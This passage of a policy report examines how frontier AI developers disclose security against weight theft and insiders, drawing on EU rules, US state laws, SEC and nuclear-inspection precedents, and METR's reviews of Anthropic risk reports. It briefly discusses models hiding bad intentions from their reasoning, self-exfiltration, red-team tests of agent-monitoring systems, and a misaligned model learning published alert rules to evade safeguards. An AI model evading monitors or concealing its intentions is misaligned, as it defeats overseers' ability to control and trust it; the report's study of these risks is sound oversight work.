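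The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet this duty. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders. It lists measures such as independent security reviews and background checks for people who could get access to unreleased weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the full Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 but can show this another way.

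A signatory gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. It also submits a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. The signatory can redact these model reports only where national-security law requires it. An American company, for example, can't give the AI Office details of defences that a US agency has classified.

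Signatories to the Code publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is broader than "trade secrets" and could cover a poor audit result that a rival couldn't use. Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require signatories to explain each removal. This is less worrying than it would be in California, because an official in the EU has the removed text.

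Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. It protects trade secrets, intellectual property, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

Some documents in the AI Office's files could still become public despite Article 78. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document under the EU's access-to-documents rules and challenge a refusal in court. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure, so a request for a security plan would usually fail. A request for a general conclusion about whether a company met its Security Goal might have a better chance.

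The Code also treats theft more seriously than the American laws do. A signatory must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights out of the company, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has died.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and asked for information about security that same month. A formal request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

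Such requests can settle points that a published framework leaves open. For example, the Commission could ask whether "insiders" includes a cloud provider's staff, and the company would have to give a specific answer. But Article 78's confidentiality rules apply to the reply, so the public may learn only that the Commission asked.

| | Who publishes | Who receives the full text | Who can challenge a redaction |
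|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework; all frontier developers publish reports on new models | Nobody automatically; the company keeps it for five years | The attorney general, by suing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Nobody automatically, as far as the published summaries of the law show; DFS may be able to ask for more | The state, including DFS |
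| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | The independent auditor | The attorney general, by suing; the auditor can report a problem |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories publish summaries where these are needed to deal with systemic risk | The AI Office | The AI Office; the public can request documents and appeal against a refusal |

### Why companies may not need to redact

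A company has to explain a redaction but not an omission. If a hypothetical framework said "We investigate any transfer of more than [redacted] megabytes", readers would learn that a fixed threshold exists, and the company would have to justify the redaction. Writing "We investigate unusual transfers" instead would reveal less and require no justification. A lawyer would probably recommend the second wording, and a company can publish a framework written this way without any redactions.

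The enforcement rules add to this incentive. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework, so each precise promise is another one it can be penalised for breaking. A company that promises to repeat background checks every six months could face a penalty for missing one, but if it promised only "appropriate" checks, the attorney general would first have to prove what was appropriate.

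Published frameworks already relied heavily on such wording before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and concluded that they worked better as internal tools than as a basis for holding companies to account. One reason was that "discretionary language limits what regulators can verify", and another was that companies put off specifying some measures, which leaves outsiders little to assess before a danger arrives. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several companies have since revised their documents, so the scores may be out of date, but the new laws do little to discourage vague language.

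SB 53 requires companies to give a reason for each redaction in the documents it covers, while Anthropic only aims to give one in its Risk Reports. Anthropic said it showed the full report to fewer staff because some information was too sensitive to share so widely. That explanation is plausible for an internal limit but would not be enough to justify a public redaction. "Too sensitive" could mean that the passage would help a thief, help a competitor or embarrass the company, and of these, SB 53 accepts only the first two as reasons to redact.

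Anthropic could fix this with little effort by labelling each redaction with one of the five grounds and a few words of description, such as "cybersecurity: the names of two monitoring tools". Readers could then count how often the company relied on each ground. A report with 30 redactions for cybersecurity and two for trade secrets would give a different impression from one with the numbers reversed, although outsiders still couldn't check individual claims.

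In the lawsuit over the White House's testing framework, the US government had to list its grounds for withholding each record. No state AI law requires a developer to give a judge such a list unless the attorney general sues.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match all three states' requirements. Because the states use nearly the same redaction clause, a company can publish one redacted text everywhere. A stricter reading of "necessary" in any one state could therefore change what people read in all of them.

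How detailed these documents should be is still an open question. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 10 November 2026) lists this among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It lets companies choose their own methods, which makes sense when security practices change quickly, because a list of required tools could soon be out of date. But officials can verify a claim only if it is specific enough to be false, so California could keep this flexibility and still ask every company the same few questions, such as which attackers it has prepared for and whether its insider programme covers contractors. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but the narrow definition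 of an incident makes this harder for model weights.

### How the SEC decided what to leave out

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publicly explained its decision on how much detail thousands of companies must disclose about their cybersecurity. In March 2022, it proposed that publicly traded companies describe their cybersecurity policies and procedures on a long list of topics, including how they prevented and detected incidents, how they planned to recover, and whether earlier incidents had led them to make changes. Many companies and industry groups objected that these descriptions could help attackers plan attacks.

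The SEC's final rule, adopted in July 2023, requires companies to describe their "processes" for managing important cybersecurity risks in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them. The SEC replaced the proposed phrase "policies and procedures" with "processes" partly to keep out operational details that attackers could use. It also dropped the proposal's headings on prevention, detection and recovery, but companies must still say whether they use outside assessors or auditors and whether they have processes for risks from their suppliers. They must also explain how the board and management oversee cybersecurity risks.

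The SEC similarly dropped a proposed requirement that companies reporting an incident say whether they had repaired the damage. The final rule focuses on the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. A company can leave out technical details about its systems, weaknesses or planned response if disclosing them would hinder its handling of the incident.

This shows where a regulator drew the line after hearing both sides, but it is weaker evidence that the line is in the right place. The commenters predicted harm and didn't have to show that a published description had ever led to a breach. The SEC was also writing for investors, who care more about losses to the company than losses to everyone else. Even so, it didn't accept that security was too sensitive to describe at all. A frontier developer that doesn't disclose who oversees its security, or whether outsiders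 test it, is withholding information that ordinary listed companies publish every year.

The incident rule also shows how a security reason for withholding information can be subject to an outside check, because a company needs the US attorney general's approval to delay disclosure on national-security grounds. Under guidelines the Department of Justice issued in December 2023, a company normally sends its request through the FBI, and approval depends on the danger posed by the announcement rather than by the attack itself.

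AT&T, a US telephone company, used this procedure in 2024. It learned on 19 April that hackers claimed to have taken records of its customers' calls and texts. The Department of Justice approved a delay on 9 May and again on 5 June, and AT&T told investors on 12 July. The public could later see who had approved the delay and when. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can make redactions it considers necessary for national security without an official's approval.

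If a listed company depends on its flagship model, the theft of that model's weights would probably be important enough to investors to trigger the incident rule. Lawyers at a much larger company with many other products might conclude that a similar theft wasn't important enough.

### No federal law has replaced the state laws

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could override its disclosure rules. Congress had not done so by November 2026, when Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with the same questions. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In July 2026, Mondaq still considered federal AI legislation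 unlikely in the near term and described the three states' laws as effectively a national standard.

A federal law could go further than the state laws or replace them with weaker rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Congress should draw on what the states have tried instead of treating it as an obstacle. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the other state laws, companies would still publish frameworks, but Illinois's auditors would lose their right to read the unredacted versions and New York's DFS would lose its power to add requirements.

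California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agency helps a company protect its weights and the contract forbids any description of that help, the company can leave it out of its framework. "Strictly" probably means that the contract has to make compliance impossible, not just awkward. A clause that covers only the agency's equipment wouldn't excuse a company from describing how it screens its own staff.

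## How can outsiders check security that is not published?

A company can show unpublished evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a conclusion. Attackers learn much less from the conclusion than they would from the evidence. How far readers should trust the conclusion depends on what the reviewer saw, who chose the reviewer and whether the reviewer could publish unfavourable findings. The most detailed public reviews of this kind have mostly examined the behaviour and abilities of AI models, not how well their weights are protected from theft.

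### How a private review works

Suppose a developer says that it meets RAND's SL3 and brings in a reviewer to check. The work has five steps.

1. **Agree the scope and standard.** The contract names the models, offices and data centres that the reviewer will examine, and the standard they will use, such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3. It should also say whether "insiders" includes contractors and cloud providers' staff.
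2. **Grant access under confidentiality.** The reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement and reads the full policies, access lists and logs, perhaps only on the company's premises.
3. **Test.** The reviewer compares the documents with what staff say and what the systems record. They might check a random sample of approvals, or use an ordinary employee's account to try to copy a harmless file that stands in for the weights.
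4. **Settle what the reviewer may publish.** The company checks the draft for secrets and factual errors. The contract should set the limits of this right before testing starts, because a company that already knows it did badly has more reason to demand cuts.
5. **Issue a conclusion.** The reviewer says which of the company's claims hold up, which don't, and how confident they are.

Random checks are better at finding repeated rule-breaking than a single theft. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that staff copied the weights 1,000 times in a year and that 20 of the copies lacked a required approval. A reviewer who checks 60 copies at random has a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. But if one of the 1,000 copies was a theft, the sample has only a 6 per cent chance of including it. A theft that bypassed the logging system wouldn't be in the records at all. A clean sample is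 therefore decent evidence that staff follow the approval rule, but poor evidence that nobody has stolen the weights.

### What different reviewers can establish

| Type of review | What it can establish | What it can't establish about weight theft and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The company's chosen controls meet general criteria and, in a Type 2 report, worked for some months | Whether those controls would stop a particular class of attacker |
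| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has an organised way of finding and managing security risks | Whether the risks it decided to accept are small |
| Testing by hired specialists | A particular route to the weights works, if the testers find one | Whether other routes exist |
| Government review | How the defences compare with threats that only intelligence agencies know about | Anything the public can use, if the results stay secret |
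| Independent review of a risk report | Whether unpublished evidence supports the company's published claims | How good the security is in areas that the report doesn't cover |

An accountancy firm issues a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audited company describes its own system and chooses the controls it thinks meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often three to 12 months. If managers are supposed to review access every quarter, the Type 2 auditor checks whether they did. The criteria don't limit how many people may copy a model's weights, so a company could get a clean report while giving access to 500 people.

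ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, compares its controls with a reference list of 93 and justifies any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. It covers only a stated scope, which might include the product that customers use but not the research systems that hold unreleased weights.

The scope of an audit matters. Google's cloud business had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification while Linwei Ding was uploading Google's confidential files. Customers mainly use these documents to judge whether their own data is safe, and Ding took Google's own secrets, so the theft doesn't mean the auditors made a mistake.

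Hired specialists can test a defence more directly by attacking it. METR's *Updates* list two related tests, although METR doesn't take payment for its work. In March 2026 METR published an account of a three-week test by one of its employees of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October it published an account of a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. The tests concerned AI agents, but a company could arrange the same kind of test of its defences against human insiders.

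If testers fail to get in, the result is harder to interpret. A spy agency could spend a year befriending an engineer, while testers might have three weeks and can't bribe or threaten anyone. Their failure is some evidence that attackers with similar time and methods would also fail, but much weaker evidence that a state would.

Governments have information about real attackers and staff with security clearances. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American AI institutes access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The institutes' testers found ways round the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. But these safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of a model, so the tests don't show how hard it would be to copy its weights. A government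 that relies on a company's models may also be reluctant to announce that the models are badly protected.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR compare several of its public risk reports with unpublished evidence, starting with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released METR's review alongside the report, as practice for requirements its own safety policy might later impose.

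An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR did the review. From 20 August, a small METR team read the full draft, the planned redactions and an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and to explain its answers. METR published the list but couldn't publish the answers.

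One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where people might spot them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates about training. The process was good at finding honest mistakes, but a company determined to mislead METR could probably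 have done so.

METR asks how much of a report the company redacted, whether its stated reasons are right, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. In 2025 the redactions were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trained its models. METR thought they struck a reasonable balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of some of the missing information to the public report.

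METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found fault with two of the labels Anthropic gave its five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as made for "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

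METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, so it relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use of the model. It also found an error that the public couldn't have found. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 surveyed employees thought the model met a certain threshold, but it told METR privately that one of them had never directly answered the question.

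METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was much more heavily redacted. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it forecasts, internal training figures and test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or three times.

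METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

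This was a stronger reason for redaction than embarrassment, and it fits the concern about giving away research methods. But if a weight-security review were redacted in a similar way, the public might learn that the reviewer was satisfied without learning which attackers or insiders the reviewer had considered.

Anthropic could also veto publication of a whole METR review until at least May 2026, although METR said this power was mainly for removing sensitive information and that it wanted to limit the power to that use. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review and no redactions in May. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. By November, METR described Anthropic's control as a right to redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing text.

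METR has published conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and said the public one understated how much research was speeding up.

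Anthropic didn't pay for the reviews. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, though AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. It doesn't need fees from any one company, but it can't do reviews like these unless companies give it access.

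The reviews contain little about weight security. In March METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe by copying itself out of the company. In an earlier draft of its report, Anthropic had said that controls protected its weights from "some forms of insider risk". METR mostly agreed, but it didn't specify which forms or test the controls against a human thief. These reviews are not evidence that Anthropic meets SL3.

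### Which of the promised reviews have taken place?

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how staff behave on an ordinary day, rather than only what staff may have prepared for a visitor. McCandlish said the work behind METR's November report had begun well before Anthropic's promise and was separate from it, so the report doesn't fulfil that promise. He called the report a good illustration of why evaluators were useful, but didn't say whether any had started. The three-week test at OpenAI wasn't a permanent arrangement either.

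METR is also investigating the summer's hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this investigation as separate from the November report. The investigation could reveal more about how a company contains its models, but it wouldn't necessarily cover employees.

The White House accord's external auditors hadn't started work by early December. The companies' deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards, so they may hire auditors before deciding what the auditors should measure. The standards might cover weight security, but a company could satisfy a general promise of an "external audit" with something close to an ordinary SOC 2 report.

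Illinois's yearly audits won't start until 2028. The auditors will see the unredacted documents, but they will mainly check whether the company follows its own framework, so they will have little to test if its promises are vague.

California has considered two bills on outside assessment. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, as passed by the Assembly in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill would directly require a developer to have its weight security audited, and neither became law in 2025. A bill signed in 2026 would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, so no official certificates or enrolled auditors could have existed under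 either bill by early December 2026.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of the policy promised only that Anthropic would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports. METR has carried out reviews, but each covers only part of the company's risks.

### Objections to private audits

An auditor who depends on the client for money or access may avoid upsetting it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that a donor-funded reviewer can have a similar problem. In this pilot, any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. If companies with bad results leave unnoticed, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

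There is good evidence that changing the rules for auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign auditors to AI companies in the same way. Security is harder to recheck than factory emissions, but a second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

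Critics also worry that too few people have the skills and clearances to do this work. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for assessing AI. But a small number of experts could do a lot. If six developers each needed five specialists for eight weeks a year, the work would take 240 person-weeks, or 48 weeks each for five people. Ordinary auditors could check approvals and training records, while the specialists judged the design of the defences and tried to break them. Only reviewers who see classified material would need a clearance.

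A third worry is that every reviewer is another person who could leak the secrets or have them stolen. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. A reviewer who kept details of several developers' defences would be a much more attractive target.

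The best protection is to give reviewers as little as possible to take away. Besides the precautions that Illinois allows, such as working on the company's premises, reviewers can divide the work so that none of them sees everything, and test whether an alert works without learning its exact settings. Some risk remains, but a few reviewers under these rules probably add less than the employees who already use the information every day. The reviewers may also find a flaw that a thief would otherwise use.

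Finally, a review may report only that the company "passed", so readers can't tell whether the auditor was strict or lenient. Suppose half of all developers have adequate security and an auditor passes 95 per cent of those. If the auditor also passes 80 per cent of the rest, a pass raises the chance that a developer's security is adequate from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. If the auditor passes just 20 per cent of the rest, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

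An auditor can publish more than a single verdict. METR gives separate ratings for a company's evidence, its reasoning and whether METR agrees with each major claim. This let METR agree with Anthropic's conclusion in May while criticising how the company had reached it. A security auditor could similarly say that a company controls employees' access well but hasn't shown that it can detect a dishonest administrator. If the auditor finds a weakness that a thief could use, it should wait until the company has fixed it before publishing it.

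### What an audit statement should contain

A public statement about weight security is worth reading only if it includes:

- who carried out the review, who chose and paid them, and any other business they have with the company
- the standard they used and the kinds of attacker it covers
- the models, sites and groups of people they examined, including contractors and cloud providers' staff, and anything they left out
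- the dates of the tests, because staff and systems change
- what they read, whom they interviewed, what they tested, and any request that the company refused
- a conclusion on each main claim, with the number of failures and whether the company has fixed and retested them
- what the company removed from the statement, why, and whether it affected the conclusion
- how confident they are and what could change their minds.

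All of this could fit on one page. For example, an invented statement might read:

"The company's board chose our firm and paid a fixed fee. In June, five of us tested whether the protection of its unreleased models met RAND's SL3 at both of its own data centres. We checked 60 of 1,000 approvals for copying weights and found two missing. The company has since made copying impossible without both approvals, and we retested this in August. The company refused our request to visit its cloud provider, so we can't say whether the provider's staff could copy the weights. It removed one paragraph about alert settings, which didn't affect our conclusions."

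## What could companies publish without helping attackers or rivals?

A company could safely tell the public which attackers it prepares for, whom its insider-threat programme covers, roughly how many people can copy its weights and when outsiders last tested its defences. It should show its network design and unfixed weaknesses only to reviewers, and it can keep a few details, such as its alert rules, inside the company. Several of these choices are disputable, and some depend on the company's size or how long it waits before publishing.

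### Can more disclosure be free?

Wang and colleagues argue that companies can probably tell the public more without harming their finances, reputation or security. They call this an opportunity for a "Pareto improvement", an economist's term for a change that makes something better and nothing worse. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues similarly "strongly believe" that neither individual companies nor the industry has reached the point where any gain in openness must make something else worse. Rishi Bommasani worked on both documents, so their views aren't independent.

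In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues expect that AI companies have missed some easy gains, because the industry is young and hasn't settled what companies should normally disclose. For example, a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and publishing takes less work when staff have already written the information down for their own use. Companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government instead, if the government can keep it secure.

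Bommasani and colleagues also think privacy is rarely a problem, because most of the information they want involves no personal data. That is true of encryption methods but less true of insider threats, where even the number of investigations is information about people.

Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could publish similar information about weight security, because at least one company had met each of their three indicators. This argument holds only if publication did not harm the companies that went first, which nobody has shown.

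A period without thefts after publication wouldn't show that publishing is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a description of its security raises a company's yearly chance of a theft from 2 to 2.5 per cent. If five companies publish, the chance that none of them suffers a theft in the next two years is 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if publishing made no difference. Two years without a theft would therefore be almost no evidence either way, and the companies might not notice a theft if one happened.

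A company's size and whether it owns its data centres also affect what it can safely publish. A company with 5,000 employees can say that 20 people are able to copy its weights without revealing who they are. If a start-up with 60 employees said the same, a spy could probably find most of the 20 on a professional networking site. A developer that owns its data centres can describe who enters them, while one that rents space may need its landlord's permission to do so.

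For insider-threat programmes, the argument depended on Anthropic alone. No company met all three indicators, so the scores don't show that a single company could safely publish everything its rivals have published between them. Facts that are harmless separately can help an attacker when combined. For example, if a company says in one document that it stores weights at three sites and in another that two of them have guards at night, a burglar would know to look for the third, which may be unguarded.

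The argument for publishing is much stronger for facts that attackers would assume anyway, such as the existence of an insider-threat programme. If a company says it can't publish something its rival has published, it should be able to explain what difference between the two companies makes publication dangerous.

Companies can also disclose insider threats when investors need to know about them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned potential shareholders that people might seek jobs under false identities to reach its proprietary information, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share it. Because it has already told investors about these threats, Anthropic could say in its safety policy whether it prepares for both without revealing anything more.

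Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weight security could undermine it. They claim only that companies can publish somewhat more than they do now, which leaves open what should be public and what should go to a smaller audience.

### A public summary and a private report

Charnock and colleagues propose one way to divide the information. Their paper covers models that companies use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the systems that run other models. They list 15 questions that a company should answer about what these models can do, what it uses them for, what safety measures it applies and how it governs their use.

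The company would publish a general report, with redactions where even a summary would reveal too much. It would share the sensitive details privately with trusted evaluators such as METR, and with regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. For example, to answer the question about who has access to the internal models, the company could publish the approximate number of employees and their seniority, and tell a regulator privately which employees they are.

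An employee who can use a model usually can't copy it, so a company would have to address access to the weights separately, though the same division would still work.

Charnock and colleagues treat training methods that shape a model's behaviour differently from safeguards that catch violations. Describing the safeguards can reveal a specific weakness, which describing the training rarely does. Similarly, a company can publish the staff training and rules in its insider-threat programme more safely than the monitoring that catches people who break the rules.

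The paper also raises a risk that older industries don't face. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could use published details to evade the safeguards. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a company that publishes the alert rules for its AI agents might inadvertently teach the agents those rules.

Pressure to publish may also make a company look less hard for problems if it has to disclose whatever it finds. The company may also cite a rival's weaker practices as proof that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep some reviews confidential, which might make companies more willing to be examined. Confidentiality could reduce the reluctance to look for problems, but the public would learn less, and companies could still compare themselves with their weakest rivals.

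They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They name four priorities for companies that can't answer everything. These include the share of changes to the company's training systems that a human expert reviews, but not the number of people with access.

For now, Charnock and colleagues let companies decide which details to make public, and they say future research should be more specific. Deciding what to disclose is the hardest part of the problem, because a company that dislikes a question can always call the answer sensitive. The US has more experience making these decisions for nuclear power plants than for AI companies.

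### How the US reports on nuclear security

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. In March 2004, it told its staff not to publish results from security inspections of individual plants. Two years later, the staff asked it to relax this rule. Luis Reyes, then the NRC's executive director for operations, warned in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006) that secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about the plants. He offered the commissioners four choices.

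| Option | What the public would learn | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the results secret | Nothing about individual plants | None |
| Publish a short letter without results | Where and when an inspection took place, and that the plant met the rules by the time inspectors left | None |
| Publish a short letter with general results | The same, plus whether inspectors found problems and in which areas | About one full-time employee |
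| Publish redacted inspection reports | Somewhat more about each plant, but only after permanent repairs | About six full-time employees |

The NRC staff recommended the letter with general results. They thought people would learn almost nothing about how well a plant was doing from a letter without results, and that the redacted reports would be "of marginal value" because so much would be missing. With about 160 inspection reports a year, they expected to need six times as many extra people to redact long documents as to write short ones for the public. AI companies could learn from this difference in staffing.

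According to an NRC (2008) list of inspection reports, the letters have been public since 8 May 2006. The NRC announced that each letter would include a summary and indicate whether inspectors had found security problems at the plant.

Critics still wanted the NRC to disclose more about security. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2008) told the NRC that it could give the public enough detail to make informed judgements without including any that would help terrorists. *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt, 2008) recorded complaints from the public that news reports and rumours were their only sources on security at their local plant. The industry's trade group thought the NRC was already open enough.

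Bill Borchardt, who had succeeded Reyes, proposed that the NRC release information about a plant's security performance only if it passed three tests:

- It doesn't reveal a weakness at one plant or a weakness that many plants share.
- It can't help anyone plan or carry out an attack.
- The plant has already corrected the problem or put adequate temporary protection in place.

The second test is the hardest to apply because almost any fact could help an attacker a little. Borchardt described two standards that the NRC had used. Under an earlier one, it withheld information that would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit". In May 2004, the commissioners widened this to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker. Under the earlier standard, an AI company could probably publish roughly how many people have access to its weights, but a cautious lawyer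 might withhold that number under the later one.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025 and also covers two plants that process highly enriched uranium. Inspectors carried out 162 security inspections and recorded 64 findings, all but two of very low significance. The NRC also ran 33 exercises in which a mock attack force tried to get past the guards. It rated 30 of the defences effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

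The NRC identified the sites with the ineffective defences, and explained how the mock attackers succeeded, only in a separate document that isn't public. But it did publish the number of findings in each area of security, and 41 of the 61 at nuclear power plants concerned cybersecurity. Its website also shows whether a plant's security findings were of very low significance or more serious, without describing the serious ones.

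These figures can mislead without context. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 recorded 123 findings, so the number fell by 48 per cent in a year. A government shutdown reduced the number of inspections in 2025, but findings per inspection also fell, from about 0.7 to 0.4. Better security may explain some of this decline, but the NRC also told inspectors in June 2025 to check only the minimum number of samples its procedures require, and checking fewer samples usually turns up fewer problems. An AI company that publishes a falling number of problems should therefore also publish how much testing it did.

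The comparison with AI has limits. The NRC defines the attackers that every plant must be able to resist, and its inspectors check the defences. AI companies have no shared definition of a "finding", so the same number could mean different things at two companies. The NRC's figures may also become less independent, because it plans to stop running the mock attacks after 2028 and instead observe one exercise that the plant runs itself.

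The NRC has judged it acceptable to publish failed security tests at places where a successful attack could release radiation. Its experience doesn't prove that these disclosures were harmless, just as two years without a known incident wouldn't prove that AI companies' disclosures were. But an AI company that refuses to publish even the number of tests it has failed should explain why disclosure would be more dangerous in its case.

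### What to publish, show to reviewers or keep inside

The table below sorts 15 items for a typical large developer. The placings are this report's own judgements, not rules from any law or findings from the works cited. They use the NRC's earlier standard, so an item is public unless disclosing it would give an attacker clear and significant help or let a rival copy something valuable. "Reviewers" means outside auditors and regulators who can keep the information secure.

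| Item | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security level the company aims for | Public | It shows which attackers the company is preparing for, and a thief can't do much with a goal |
| Security level that an outside reviewer found | Public (disputed) | A goal means little unless readers know how close the company is |
| Existence of an insider-threat programme | Public | Attackers already assume there is one |
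| Groups of people the programme covers | Public (disputed) | It settles whether contractors, executives and cloud providers' staff count as insiders |
| Who runs the programme and who oversees them | Public | Someone has to answer for it, and employees need to know whom to approach |
| Number of people who can copy the weights, in bands | Public (disputed) | It shows whether access is tight without showing whom to recruit |
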